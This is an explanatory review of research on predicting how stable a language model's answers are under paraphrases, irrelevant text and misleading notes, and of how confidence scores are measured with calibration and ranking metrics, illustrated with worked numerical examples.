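# Predicting language model stability from responses to input perturbations

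## What is predicted and how predictions are scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often give a different answer when someone rewords a question, shuffles its answer options or adds an irrelevant sentence. Such a small, deliberate change is called a perturbation. Several research groups perturb a question many times, turn the language model's responses into numbers, and train a small statistical model on those numbers to output a probability, usually the probability that the original answer is correct.

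A trustworthy probability that an answer is correct would be useful because people who put real questions to a model have no answer key, and a fluent wrong answer looks much like a fluent right one. A program could accept the answers that score above some threshold and reply "I do not know" to the rest, as *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes. But an answer that never changes can still be wrong, so predicting stability is different from predicting correctness, and the two are easy to confuse.

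### How a language model produces an answer

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives the model, including the question and any instructions, background passage or worked examples. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. It generates its answer one token at a time. At each step, it condenses the prompt and the answer so far into a long list of numbers, the final hidden state, and uses this to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into token probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

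The program then picks a token, either by always taking the most probable one or by sampling, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. With sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, so an answer that changes after a rewording may have changed partly by chance. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore turned sampling off in *Same Question, Different Answers* before measuring the effect of paraphrases.

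Token probabilities also give the oldest kind of confidence score for a whole answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) explains that this score is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For an answer of n tokens, the nth root of the product is often used instead, so that long answers do not score low just because of their length. A two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.72, or about 0.85 after taking the square root. The alternatives are to ask the model to state its confidence in words or to observe its behaviour, such as how it responds to perturbed inputs.

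The measurements a researcher can make depend on their access to the model. With white-box access, they can read the model's internal numbers, such as logits and hidden states. With black-box access, they see only its outputs. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) argued for methods that need only the generated text, because companies serve many models only over the internet and many others are too large for most people to run.

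### Stability, correctness and the four cases

Let $a_0$ be the model's answer to the original question, and $a_1, \dots, a_k$ its answers to $k$ perturbed versions. The stability of $a_0$ is the share of perturbed versions that receive the same answer:

$$s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[a_j = a_0]$$

The bracket is 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they differ, and each mismatch is called a flip. Correctness is measured by comparing $a_0$ with a reference answer, without using the perturbed versions. An invented example with $k = 5$ and a stability threshold of 0.8 shows how stability and correctness can differ.

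| Question | Original answer | Answers to five perturbed versions | Stability | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia? | Canberra | Canberra (five times) | 1.0 | stable and right |
| Capital of Turkey? | Istanbul | Istanbul (five times) | 1.0 | stable and wrong |
| Edges of a cube? | 12 | 12, 8, 12, 6, 8 | 0.4 | unstable and right |
| Year of the first Nobel Prizes? | 1905 | 1901, 1905, 1901, 1895, 1903 | 0.2 | unstable and wrong |

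The reference answers are Canberra, Ankara, 12 and 1901. In the last row, the model gave the right year for two of the rewordings but not for the original wording. Faghih and colleagues track such cases by counting separately the questions a model gets right on at least one wording and those it gets right on all of them.

Researchers do not all define stability in the same way, and the differences affect what counts as a flip. For factual questions, Faghih and colleagues first grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and then compare the grades. On that scheme the change from 1905 to 1895 disappears, because both are simply incorrect. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, object to measures built on accuracy for just this reason: they cannot distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from a model that gives a new wrong answer each time. Their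 own index needs no reference answer. Take a set of prompts with the same intent, and let $y_j$ be the response, $L_j$ tokens long, that the model gives to prompt $x_j$. For every other prompt $x_i$ in the set they compute

$$d_{ij} = \frac{\bigl|\log P(y_j \mid x_i) - \log P(y_j \mid x_j)\bigr|}{L_j}$$

They take the response to one prompt and measure how much its probability, per token, changes under another prompt. The index for the set is the average of $d_{ij}$ over all ordered pairs of different prompts. This index can be above zero even when every response is identical, because the probability of the same response can still change between prompts. Unlike the simple share, it requires access to token probabilities.

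*CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) uses a measure between these two, called "prediction instability". It adds misleading statements to the prompt and weights each flip by the model's confidence in the new answer. If that confidence were always 1, prediction instability would equal one minus the stability defined above.

All four cases occur in real data. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from financial examinations and company reports, with three variants for each kind of perturbation. They measured consistency using entropy, which reflects how evenly the answers spread over different options, and set the threshold at 0.8. Of 23,170 observations (the same question recurs under several kinds of perturbation), 84.5% were consistent and right, 6.8% inconsistent and right, 3.5% inconsistent and wrong, and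 5.2% consistent and wrong.

Stability is related to correctness but is a different quantity. Errors were far more frequent among the inconsistent observations (about 34%) than among the consistent ones (about 6%). But if a perfect predictor of stability were used to detect errors in these data, about two in three of its flags would be false, because 1,577 of the 2,378 inconsistent observations were correct. It would also miss 1,213 wrong answers among the consistent observations, more than it would catch.

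The two tasks also need different labels. A researcher can label an answer as stable just by querying the model again, but labeling it as correct requires a reference answer and a way to compare the two, and the comparison can be wrong. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a study of AI agents that act in several steps, automatic grading marked 52 of 61 consistent cases on hard questions as incorrect, but about 30% of those 52 were correct answers worded differently. A predictor trained on such labels learns to predict the grader's mistakes as well as the model's.

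Once a researcher has collected the answers to the perturbed versions of a prompt, stability over those versions can be computed by counting. It needs to be predicted only when the predictor works from other information, such as the original prompt and response alone, or a few perturbations from which it must forecast the effect of others. Correctness still has to be predicted, however many perturbed answers the researcher has.

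### From responses to a probability

Most methods in this area perturb the input, collect the responses, compute features from them, train a predictor on labelled questions, and then output a probability. For example, in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) alter the text of a prompt in several ways, such as translating it into French and back, and collect five responses for each kind of alteration. They then reduce the responses to features, the numbers the predictor takes as input. One feature is the number of groups of responses with distinct meanings, and another is the average overlap in wording between responses.

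The predictor is a classifier, a statistical model that assigns items to classes, here "correct" and "incorrect". To train it, Pedapati and colleagues labelled each original response 1 if its word overlap with the reference answer exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. They trained the classifier on 1,000 labelled questions and tested it on the rest of each dataset. Testing on unseen questions is necessary because a classifier can fit accidents of its training questions that don't carry over to new ones.

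Their classifier is logistic regression, about the simplest there is. It multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds a constant $b$, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

Training finds the weights that best fit the labels. Suppose that training with stability as the only feature gives $b = -1$ and $w = 3$. The classifier then assigns the four invented answers above a probability of being correct of 0.88 for Canberra, 0.88 for Istanbul, 0.55 for the cube and 0.40 for the Nobel Prizes. No weights could separate Canberra from Istanbul, because they have the same stability. To tell them apart, the classifier would need another feature on which they differ, perhaps the probability of the answer's tokens. This is one reason researchers compute many features rather than just one.

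Researchers with white-box access can also measure stability inside the model. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) leaves the prompt unchanged and pushes the final hidden state in the direction that makes the chosen token less probable. It records 75 features for each token and passes them to a small neural network. Jawad and Caragea, by contrast, fit only two parameters of an S-shaped curve like the one in logistic regression. All three methods use stability as evidence to predict correctness.

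### Four scores for ten answers

How good are the resulting probabilities? Four measures recur in the literature, and one invented set of ten answers is enough to work through all of them. Six of the ten answers are right. The predictor has given them these confidence scores, from highest to lowest:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
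| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Outcome | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

Calibration is agreement between scores and results: of the answers that score 0.7, about 70% should be right. The expected calibration error, or ECE, estimates how far a predictor departs from this. One sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by score, takes the gap between accuracy and average score in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps with weights according to the number of answers in each bin:

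$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With two bins divided at 0.5, the upper five answers have an average score of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.05. The lower five have an average score of 0.30 and an accuracy of 0.40, a gap of 0.10. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.075. With ten bins of width 0.1, the same scores give an ECE of 0.215, because most bins contain only one or two answers and a single error can produce a large gap. Real test sets are much larger, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that researchers seldom justify their choice of bins.

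The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each score $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

Answer 1 contributes $(0.95 - 1)^2 = 0.0025$, and answer 3 contributes $0.85^2 = 0.7225$. The ten contributions add up to 1.9125, so the Brier score is 0.191. Lower scores are better. Answer 3, the confident mistake, accounts for more than a third of the total. A predictor that relies on stability incurs this kind of penalty when an answer is stable but wrong.

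AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, concerns order only. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer $x^+$ has a higher score $\hat{s}$ than a randomly chosen wrong one $x^-$, with ties counted as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\bigl(\hat{s}(x^+) > \hat{s}(x^-)\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\bigl(\hat{s}(x^+) = \hat{s}(x^-)\bigr)$$

Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. Only two right answers (1 and 2) score higher than wrong answer 3, five score higher than wrong answer 7, and all six score higher than wrong answers 9 and 10. The right answer therefore scores higher in 2 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 19 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.792, where 1 is a perfect order and 0.5 is guessing.

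The accuracy-rejection curve puts the order to use. One discards the answers with the lowest scores, one after another, and plots the accuracy of those that remain. With outcomes sorted from the lowest score to the highest, the accuracy after $r$ rejections is

$$A(r) = \frac{1}{N-r}\sum_{i=r+1}^{N} y_{(i)}$$

The curve for the ten answers takes the values 0.60, 0.67, 0.75, 0.71, 0.83, 0.80, 0.75, 0.67, 1.00 and 1.00, with only answer 1 left at the last point. The late dip to 0.67 again comes from answer 3, which is by then one of three answers left. Researchers usually report the area under the curve, AUARC, which *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation* (2024) computes by joining neighbouring points with straight lines. Here the area is 0.798 if the last value is extended to the right-hand edge. With six right answers out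 of ten, random rejection would give about 0.60 and a perfect order only 0.907, so AUARC values for models of different accuracy are not directly comparable.

### Calibrated without being useful, and useful without being calibrated

A rule that gives all ten answers the score 0.60, their average accuracy, has an ECE of exactly zero, because all the answers fall into one bin where the average score and the accuracy are both 0.60. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) prove the general case in the same way for a closely related measure in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. But the rule cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, and rejecting answers by score is no better than rejecting them at random.

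The opposite failure occurs if the six right answers each get 0.95 and the four wrong ones each get 0.90. Every right answer then ranks above every wrong one, but the numbers are badly off, because 0.90 implies that an answer will be right nine times in ten, and all four answers with that number are wrong.

| Scores | ECE, two bins | ECE, ten bins | Brier score | AUROC | AUARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
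| Invented predictor | 0.075 | 0.215 | 0.191 | 0.792 | 0.798 |
| 0.60 for every answer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.240 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| 0.95 if right, 0.90 if wrong | 0.330 | 0.390 | 0.326 | 1.000 | 0.907 |

ECE alone ranks the constant rule best of the three. The Brier score does better by ranking the invented predictor above the constant rule, but it ranks the perfect order last. A milder version of the problem with ECE occurs when a model is very accurate. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that uniformly high confidence can then produce a deceptively low ECE. For example, if 95% of answers are right, giving every answer a score of 0.97 produces an ECE of only 0.02.

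Matta and colleagues stress that calibration also depends on both the score and the dataset. The constant score of 0.60 is perfectly calibrated on all ten answers, but its calibration error is 0.60 on the four wrong answers alone and 0.40 on the six right ones. An unchanged predictor can therefore lose its calibration when it is used on harder questions than those in the test.

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) benchmarks confidence estimators on models that write out long chains of reasoning. The estimator with the best AUROC did not have the best ECE.

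Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard AUROC as less useful for deployment because users want the confidence number they see to be meaningful. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC, on the grounds that a model's stated confidence is often on the wrong scale but still ranks answers sensibly. Lin and colleagues also prioritize good ranking over reducing overconfidence.

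The disagreement is partly about purpose. A ranking is enough to choose which tenth of the answers a human should check, but weighing the harm of an error against the effort of checking requires real probabilities. Poor calibration is easier to repair than a lack of ranking. In the last row of the table, a researcher with some labelled answers could learn to map 0.95 to 1 and 0.90 to 0, and every measure would reach its best value. Ordinary calibration methods rescale scores in this way, but they cannot separate answers that all have the same score.

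## How often answers change and whether the change signals error

A predictor based on stability works only if some answers change under perturbation. Average accuracy is a poor guide to how often they change, because a model can lose some right answers, gain as many others, and keep the same score.

### Steady averages, unsteady answers

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested this with meaningless text. They generated strings of three to eight random letters, removed those that occur in ordinary English, and joined the rest into ten passages of 10,000 tokens each. They put a passage before each question. The 1,690 questions came from MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice examination questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many disciplines) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). Eight models answered the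 questions with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

The models sampled their answers, so each model had some chance of getting a question right rather than a fixed outcome. Zhang and colleagues estimated that chance from 20 answers without a passage and 20 with one, two for each of the ten passages. If $s_{i0}$ is the chance on question $i$ without a passage and $s_{ij}$ the chance with passage $j$, the change on that question is

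$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}$$

where $M$ is the number of passages. The average of $\Delta_i$ over all questions is the change in accuracy. The average of $|\Delta_i|$, which they call instability, ignores the direction of the change. Suppose a model's right answers fall from 18 in 20 to 8 in 20 on one question and rise from 8 to 18 on another. Its accuracy has not moved, but its instability is 0.5. A further measure is the average loss among the tenth of questions that lose most.

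| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without passage (%) | Change in accuracy (points) | Instability (points) | Loss in worst tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Grok 4.20, MMLU-Pro | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

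The clearest case is GPT-4.1, whose accuracy on MMLU-Pro did not change even though its chance of a right answer fell by about 20 points on the worst-hit tenth of the questions. For most questions, the chance of a right answer hardly changed. On MMLU-Pro, the most improved tenth and the most degraded tenth together made up 88.3% of the total change. These figures measure only correctness, so replacing one wrong answer with another counts as no change. A model that gets almost everything wrong, as GPT-4.1 does on Humanity's Last Exam, can therefore look stable.

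Just ten tokens of nonsense produced measurable changes. Reasoning reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to think step by step, its loss in the worst tenth of MMLU-Pro fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. Training can increase the loss. The instruction-tuned version of the open model Gemma 4 12B scored 20 points higher than the base version on MMLU, an older exam benchmark, but its loss in the worst tenth rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points. A predictor fitted to one version of a model may therefore be inaccurate for the next.

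### Why the question alone is not enough

Which questions are affected depends heavily on the model. Zhang and colleagues correlated per-question changes between every pair of models and found an average correlation of 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. Of the 50 MMLU-Pro questions that worsened most in one model, about eight were also among the 50 that worsened most in another, compared with five expected by chance. Measurement noise cannot explain this, because random halves of each model's trials correlated at 0.73 on average on MMLU-Pro. They calculate that a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have shown up as at least 0.22.

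A predictor that reads only the question gives the same output for every model. On these data, it could not predict which answers an irrelevant passage will worsen across models, because the models share almost no pattern for it to learn. Zhang and colleagues tested one obvious property of questions, ambiguity, by having three models flag ambiguous or underspecified questions. The number of flags had almost no correlation with the direction or size of GPT-5.4's changes.

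Training a question-only predictor for one particular model is more promising, since each model's changes are repeatable. But the changes also depend on the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues compared four kinds of irrelevant text on GPT-5.4: nonsense words, random tokens, web pages, and earlier questions with their answers. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between changes under different kinds of text was 0.37. The correlation between changes under 10 tokens of nonsense and changes under 10,000 tokens was only 0.08. A predictor would therefore need the model and the perturbation as inputs along with the question, or else some measurement from the model itself.

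### Flips under paraphrase

Rewording a question is a more realistic perturbation than putting nonsense in front of it. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase questions from four benchmarks: SimpleQA, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (school arithmetic in words) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). They discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original or that failed either of two checks of meaning, one by a language model and one by a classifier that tests whether each question implies the other.

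Across 13 models, average accuracy usually changed by less than five points and never by more than 7.3. Faghih and colleagues defined the mismatch rate as the share of original answers whose grade differed from the majority grade across wordings. For Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model, the mismatch rate on TruthfulQA was 23.1%, even though the majority answers and the original ones were equally accurate.

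By their figures, GPT-4.1 first answered 912 of 970 GSM8K questions correctly and 58 incorrectly. Under paraphrase, the majority answer changed from right to wrong on about 17 questions and from wrong to right on about 13. These roughly 30 changes mostly cancelled out, so the number of correct answers fell by only about four.

### Telling a real effect from sampling noise

Suppose a model answers a question with A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. If someone asks the same question twice, the answers differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A researcher who samples one answer before and one after a perturbation would therefore count a flip in about a third of cases, even if the perturbation had no effect.

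Turning sampling off, as Faghih and colleagues did, removes this noise but also hides the size of an effect. The answer changes if the model's preference for A falls from 51% to 49%, but not if it falls from 95% to 55%. Zhang and colleagues left sampling on and estimated the noise. They drew two sets of answers from the trials without a passage, treated one set as if it came from perturbed prompts, and computed the instability that appeared by chance. For GPT-5.5 on SimpleQA, the observed instability was 6.1 points and the chance level was 3.7, so more than half of the apparent effect was noise. The instability figures in the table above have the chance level subtracted.

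That correction applies to an average over many questions. For a single prompt, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, proposed a hypothesis test called Distribution-Based Perturbation Analysis. It starts from the assumption that the perturbation has no effect and asks how surprising the responses would then be. The test has four steps:

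1. Sample $k$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_k$ to the original prompt and $k$ responses $y'_1, \dots, y'_k$ to the perturbed one.
2. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure the similarity $s$ between pairs by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Collect the similarities among the original responses, $P_0 = \{s(y_i, y_j) : i \neq j\}$, and those between original and perturbed responses, $P_1 = \{s(y_i, y'_j)\}$.
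3. Measure the gap $\omega$ between these two collections. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and has a fixed maximum.
4. Pool all $2k$ responses, deal them at random into two groups of $k$, and recompute the gap. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random deals whose gap $\omega^*$ is at least as large as the one observed:

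$$p = \Pr(\omega^* \geq \omega \mid \text{no effect})$$

In an invented example, similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. The original prompt yields A, A, A, A, B and the perturbed prompt yields B, B, B, B, A. Among the original responses, 6 of 10 pairs match, while across the two groups 8 of 25 do. There are 252 ways to assign the ten responses to the two prompts, five each, and 52 of them produce a gap at least this large, so $p$ is 0.21. The preference seems to have reversed, but a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in five. If the original prompt had yielded five As and the perturbed prompt five Bs, $p$ would be 2/252, or 0.008.

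The test can miss a change in behaviour because it never compares the perturbed responses with one another. Suppose the model is evenly split between A and B, and the perturbation makes it answer A every time. About half of the pairs of original responses match, and so do about half of the pairs that combine an original response with a perturbed one. The gap between the two is therefore close to zero, even though the behaviour has changed. Including the similarities among the perturbed responses would reveal the change.

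Rauba and colleagues applied the test to paraphrased prompts and counted how often $p$ fell below 0.05. This happened for 5% of paraphrases with GPT-3.5, the rate expected if nothing had changed, 15% with GPT-4, 25% with Llama 3.1 8B and 33% with Gemma 2 9B. They conclude that more powerful models are more robust, but the evidence for a ranking is weak. GPT-4's rate had a standard deviation of 30 points over five runs, and GPT-2, a far weaker model, had a rate of 18%, lower than Llama's. They also acknowledge that the choice of similarity measure can significantly affect the results. An embedding may barely change when a digit changes at the end of a long solution, and may shift when the tone changes but the answer doesn't, so exact matching is safer for short answers.

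### From instability to error

The usual argument is that answers that change are more likely to be wrong because they are more often guesses. When a model has learned a fact, it gives one answer far more probability than any other, so a small perturbation leaves that answer on top. When it is guessing, it spreads its probability over several answers, and a small perturbation can put a different one on top. CaliDist, the method by Jawad and Caragea, depends on this link between change and error.

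Some evidence suggests that hesitant answers change more. Zhang and colleagues measured a model's hesitation on a question as $s_{i0}(1 - s_{i0})$, which is largest when the model is right half the time. Hesitation correlated at 0.66 with the squared size of the change when both were computed from the same trials, so the same sampling noise affected both. With separate trials the correlation was 0.21, where sampling noise limits any such estimate to roughly 0.43. A stability-based predictor has the same problem if its features and label are computed from shared samples. Hesitation had almost no correlation with the direction of the change, so it can help identify which answers will change but not whether they will get better or worse.

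The step from movement to error is easier to check with a formula. Let $f_W$ be the share of wrong answers that are unstable and $f_R$ the share of right answers that are. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{unstable})}{\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{unstable})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{wrong})}{\Pr(\text{right})} \times \frac{f_W}{f_R}$$

Instability is a sign of error when $f_W/f_R$ is above 1 and of correctness when it is below 1. Faghih and colleagues report, for each model, how often at least two wordings of a question received different labels. They give this rate separately for questions the model first got right and for the rest, which include questions it declined to answer.

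| Model and benchmark | Original accuracy (%) | Disagreement if first right (%) | Disagreement if not first right (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0 | 25.9 | 36.2 | 1.40 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 80.6 | 46.9 | 68.3 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 22.7 | 54.2 | 2.39 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.8 | 55.3 | 48.6 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 33.9 | 42.1 | 1.24 |
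| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8 | 60.4 | 40.8 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, SimpleQA | 15.7 | 44.2 | 22.6 | 0.51 |

The argument holds on GSM8K, where all 20 models and reasoning settings disagreed with themselves more on questions they first got wrong. It mostly fails on SimpleQA, where 16 of the 18 settings with any right answers disagreed more on questions they first got right. On TruthfulQA, the result varied with accuracy. All five settings with an accuracy under 31% disagreed more on questions they first got right, while all 14 settings with an accuracy over 35% disagreed more on questions they first got wrong.

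The reversal occurs because, when a model gets few questions right, its correct answers tend to depend on the wording. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions wrong under every wording and each of the other 20 right under half of all wordings. On the original wording, it will answer about ten questions correctly, all from those 20. Of its roughly 90 wrong answers, 80 will stay wrong when the question is reworded. If the model instead gets the 80 right under every wording, all of its errors will come from the other 20.

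Part of the reversal also comes from SimpleQA's grading, which counts a change from one wrong answer to another as no change. If a classifier's stability feature compares grades or other coarse labels, the weights it learns on an easy benchmark could therefore have the wrong sign for a hard one.

The amount of disagreement matters too. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, a single dissenting paraphrase is weak evidence of error, being only 1.4 times as common for wrong answers as for right ones. An overturned majority is much stronger evidence, since it happened to 22.4% of the wrong answers and 1.9% of the right ones, a ratio of about 12. But right answers are so common that flagging the 30 overturned answers would catch 13 errors and raise 17 false alarms. It would also miss the other 45 errors.

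### Firm mistakes and fair changes of mind

Methods that use only paraphrases cannot detect many of those missed errors. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to every wording of about 64% of the GSM8K questions it first got wrong. The argument that instability signals error depends on errors coming from guessing, but a model can also learn something false and assign it most of the probability.

The argument can also fail in the other direction, when a perturbation changes what the question means. A model that answers both versions correctly will then give two different answers. Even careful filtering misses some of these cases. When people checked about 1,250 of the paraphrase pairs that Faghih and colleagues collected, they agreed with the filters on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs. Each question has more than eight paraphrases, so if 7.6% of paraphrases altered the meaning and were spread evenly, about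 half of the questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase.

Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis using only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted as equivalent. They conclude that the main patterns hold, and the mismatch rate hardly changed for weaker models, going from 12.7% to 12.8% for GPT-3.5. But it fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. For accurate models, a good part of the apparent instability may have come from paraphrases that were not equivalent to the original problems.

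Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, used a problem in which Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than 4 times as much. The question asks for their combined weight, which is 623 pounds. The researchers added a note that Alex's recorded weight "in this dataset" is 497 pounds, one less than the calculation gives. GPT-5.5 switched to 622 in nine of ten trials, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten, and Claude Opus 4.7 in three. GPT-5.5 and Gemini usually identified the conflict and treated the note as a correction. That reading is defensible, so their switches are little evidence of whether 623 was a sound answer to the original question. A predictor trained on such switches would learn to penalize models for using new information. Nonsense passages avoid this problem because they contain no information to use.

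### Asking a model whether its answer would change

Zeng and colleagues tried to predict whether a model's answer would change, rather than whether it was correct. They showed the model the original and perturbed prompts and asked whether the perturbation would change its answer. To get the true label, they sampled several responses to each prompt and checked whether the most common answer differed between the two prompts. The questions came from GSM8K and from benchmarks on coding, safety and social bias.

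In the example about Grace and Alex, all three models predicted that they would ignore the note and keep their answer. Claude's prediction was right for its usual answer, and the other two models' predictions were wrong. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, tested on 100 examples each, scored an average of 0.756 on the yes-or-no task of predicting whether their answers would change. This average means little by itself, because a model whose answers flip in only 5% of cases can score 0.95 by always replying "no". Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor that always gives the most common label, and call the remainder skill. By this measure, some small and mid-sized models predicted flips better than several stronger ones.

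Their benchmark also includes eight other tasks, such as estimating how often an answer would flip or choosing which of three changes would be most likely to flip it. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill of 18 models across all nine tasks, at 0.147. They describe the maximum skill as 1, but no model can reach that when the dummy predictor scores well. If always saying "no" scores 0.7, perfect prediction adds only 0.3. The best result is therefore modest, but closer to the achievable maximum than a ceiling of 1 suggests.

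Sampling noise also affects the labels. In one coding example, two of five programs contained an explicit loop before the perturbation and all five did afterwards, which counted as a flip. Randomly splitting those ten programs into two groups of five would produce a difference at least that large one time in six. In another example, one of three perturbations was labeled the correct choice because it produced one refusal in five samples and the other two produced none. Even a predictor that represented the model accurately could not do well on labels like these.

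Zeng and colleagues trained the models on examples from about 100 other datasets using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each correct prediction. This raised average skill over the nine tasks for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. To test whether each model was using information about itself that other models lacked, Zeng and colleagues had the models predict each other's flip rates. The trained Qwen model predicted Llama's flips better than Llama did, though Qwen and GPT-OSS each had an advantage in predicting their own. Overall, Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage for models predicting their own flips.

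This seems to conflict with the finding that irrelevant text affects different questions in different models, but the type of perturbation probably explains the difference. A note about Alex's weight or an instruction to use certain variable names is meaningful, so any capable reader can reason about its probable effect. There is nothing to reason about in random letters, so their effect depends on details of the particular model. Asking a model about flips should therefore work best for meaningful perturbations, which are also the most likely to change the question.

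### Reading fragility from the hidden state

A researcher with white-box access can look inside the model for signs that its answer will flip. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, did this for three open models that write code. They used CWEval, a benchmark covering five programming languages, which tests whether each program works and whether it contains a particular security weakness. For each token of a prompt they made 18 mutations, of which six changed one character, six changed three characters, and six replaced the token with a similar one. Sampling was off, and repeated runs of the original prompts gave different results in only 2 of 324 cases, so nearly all the changes came from the mutations.

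Changing a single character in a prompt could make the generated code insecure. In a prompt for a program that unpacks an archive, replacing the comma after "otherwise" with a V led DeepSeek-Coder to leave out the check that stops a malicious archive from writing files outside its folder. Mutations near the middle of the prompt did the most harm on average. But at most of the sensitive positions, only a few of the 18 mutations had any effect, so position alone does not determine the result.

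Sternfeld and colleagues then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict before the model wrote any code whether the program would both work and be secure. Each probe's input was the hidden state of one layer at the last token of the mutated prompt. They trained a separate probe for each combination of model, language and type of weakness. The result on a task's original prompt is fixed, so predicting the result on a mutated prompt also predicts whether the mutation causes a flip.

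The average AUROC was 0.753 for input-handling weaknesses, where the model must add a check, and 0.674 for insecure defaults, where the fault is one local choice, such as a weak encryption algorithm. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the model's representation of the prompt already partly shows the need for a check, whereas the model chooses an algorithm later, as it writes.

Two design choices limit how far these scores apply to a working predictor. Sternfeld and colleagues trained probes only where at least 10% of the mutations changed the result, which leaves out the many tasks where flips are rare. They also split the mutations at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. A prompt of 100 to 146 tokens yields roughly 1,800 to 2,600 mutations, so a probe tested on one mutation has usually been trained on others of the same token. The scores show that the hidden state helps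 a probe distinguish harmful from harmless changes to a prompt it was trained on, which is easier than predicting flips on a new prompt.

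## Rewording the prompt and training a classifier on the answers

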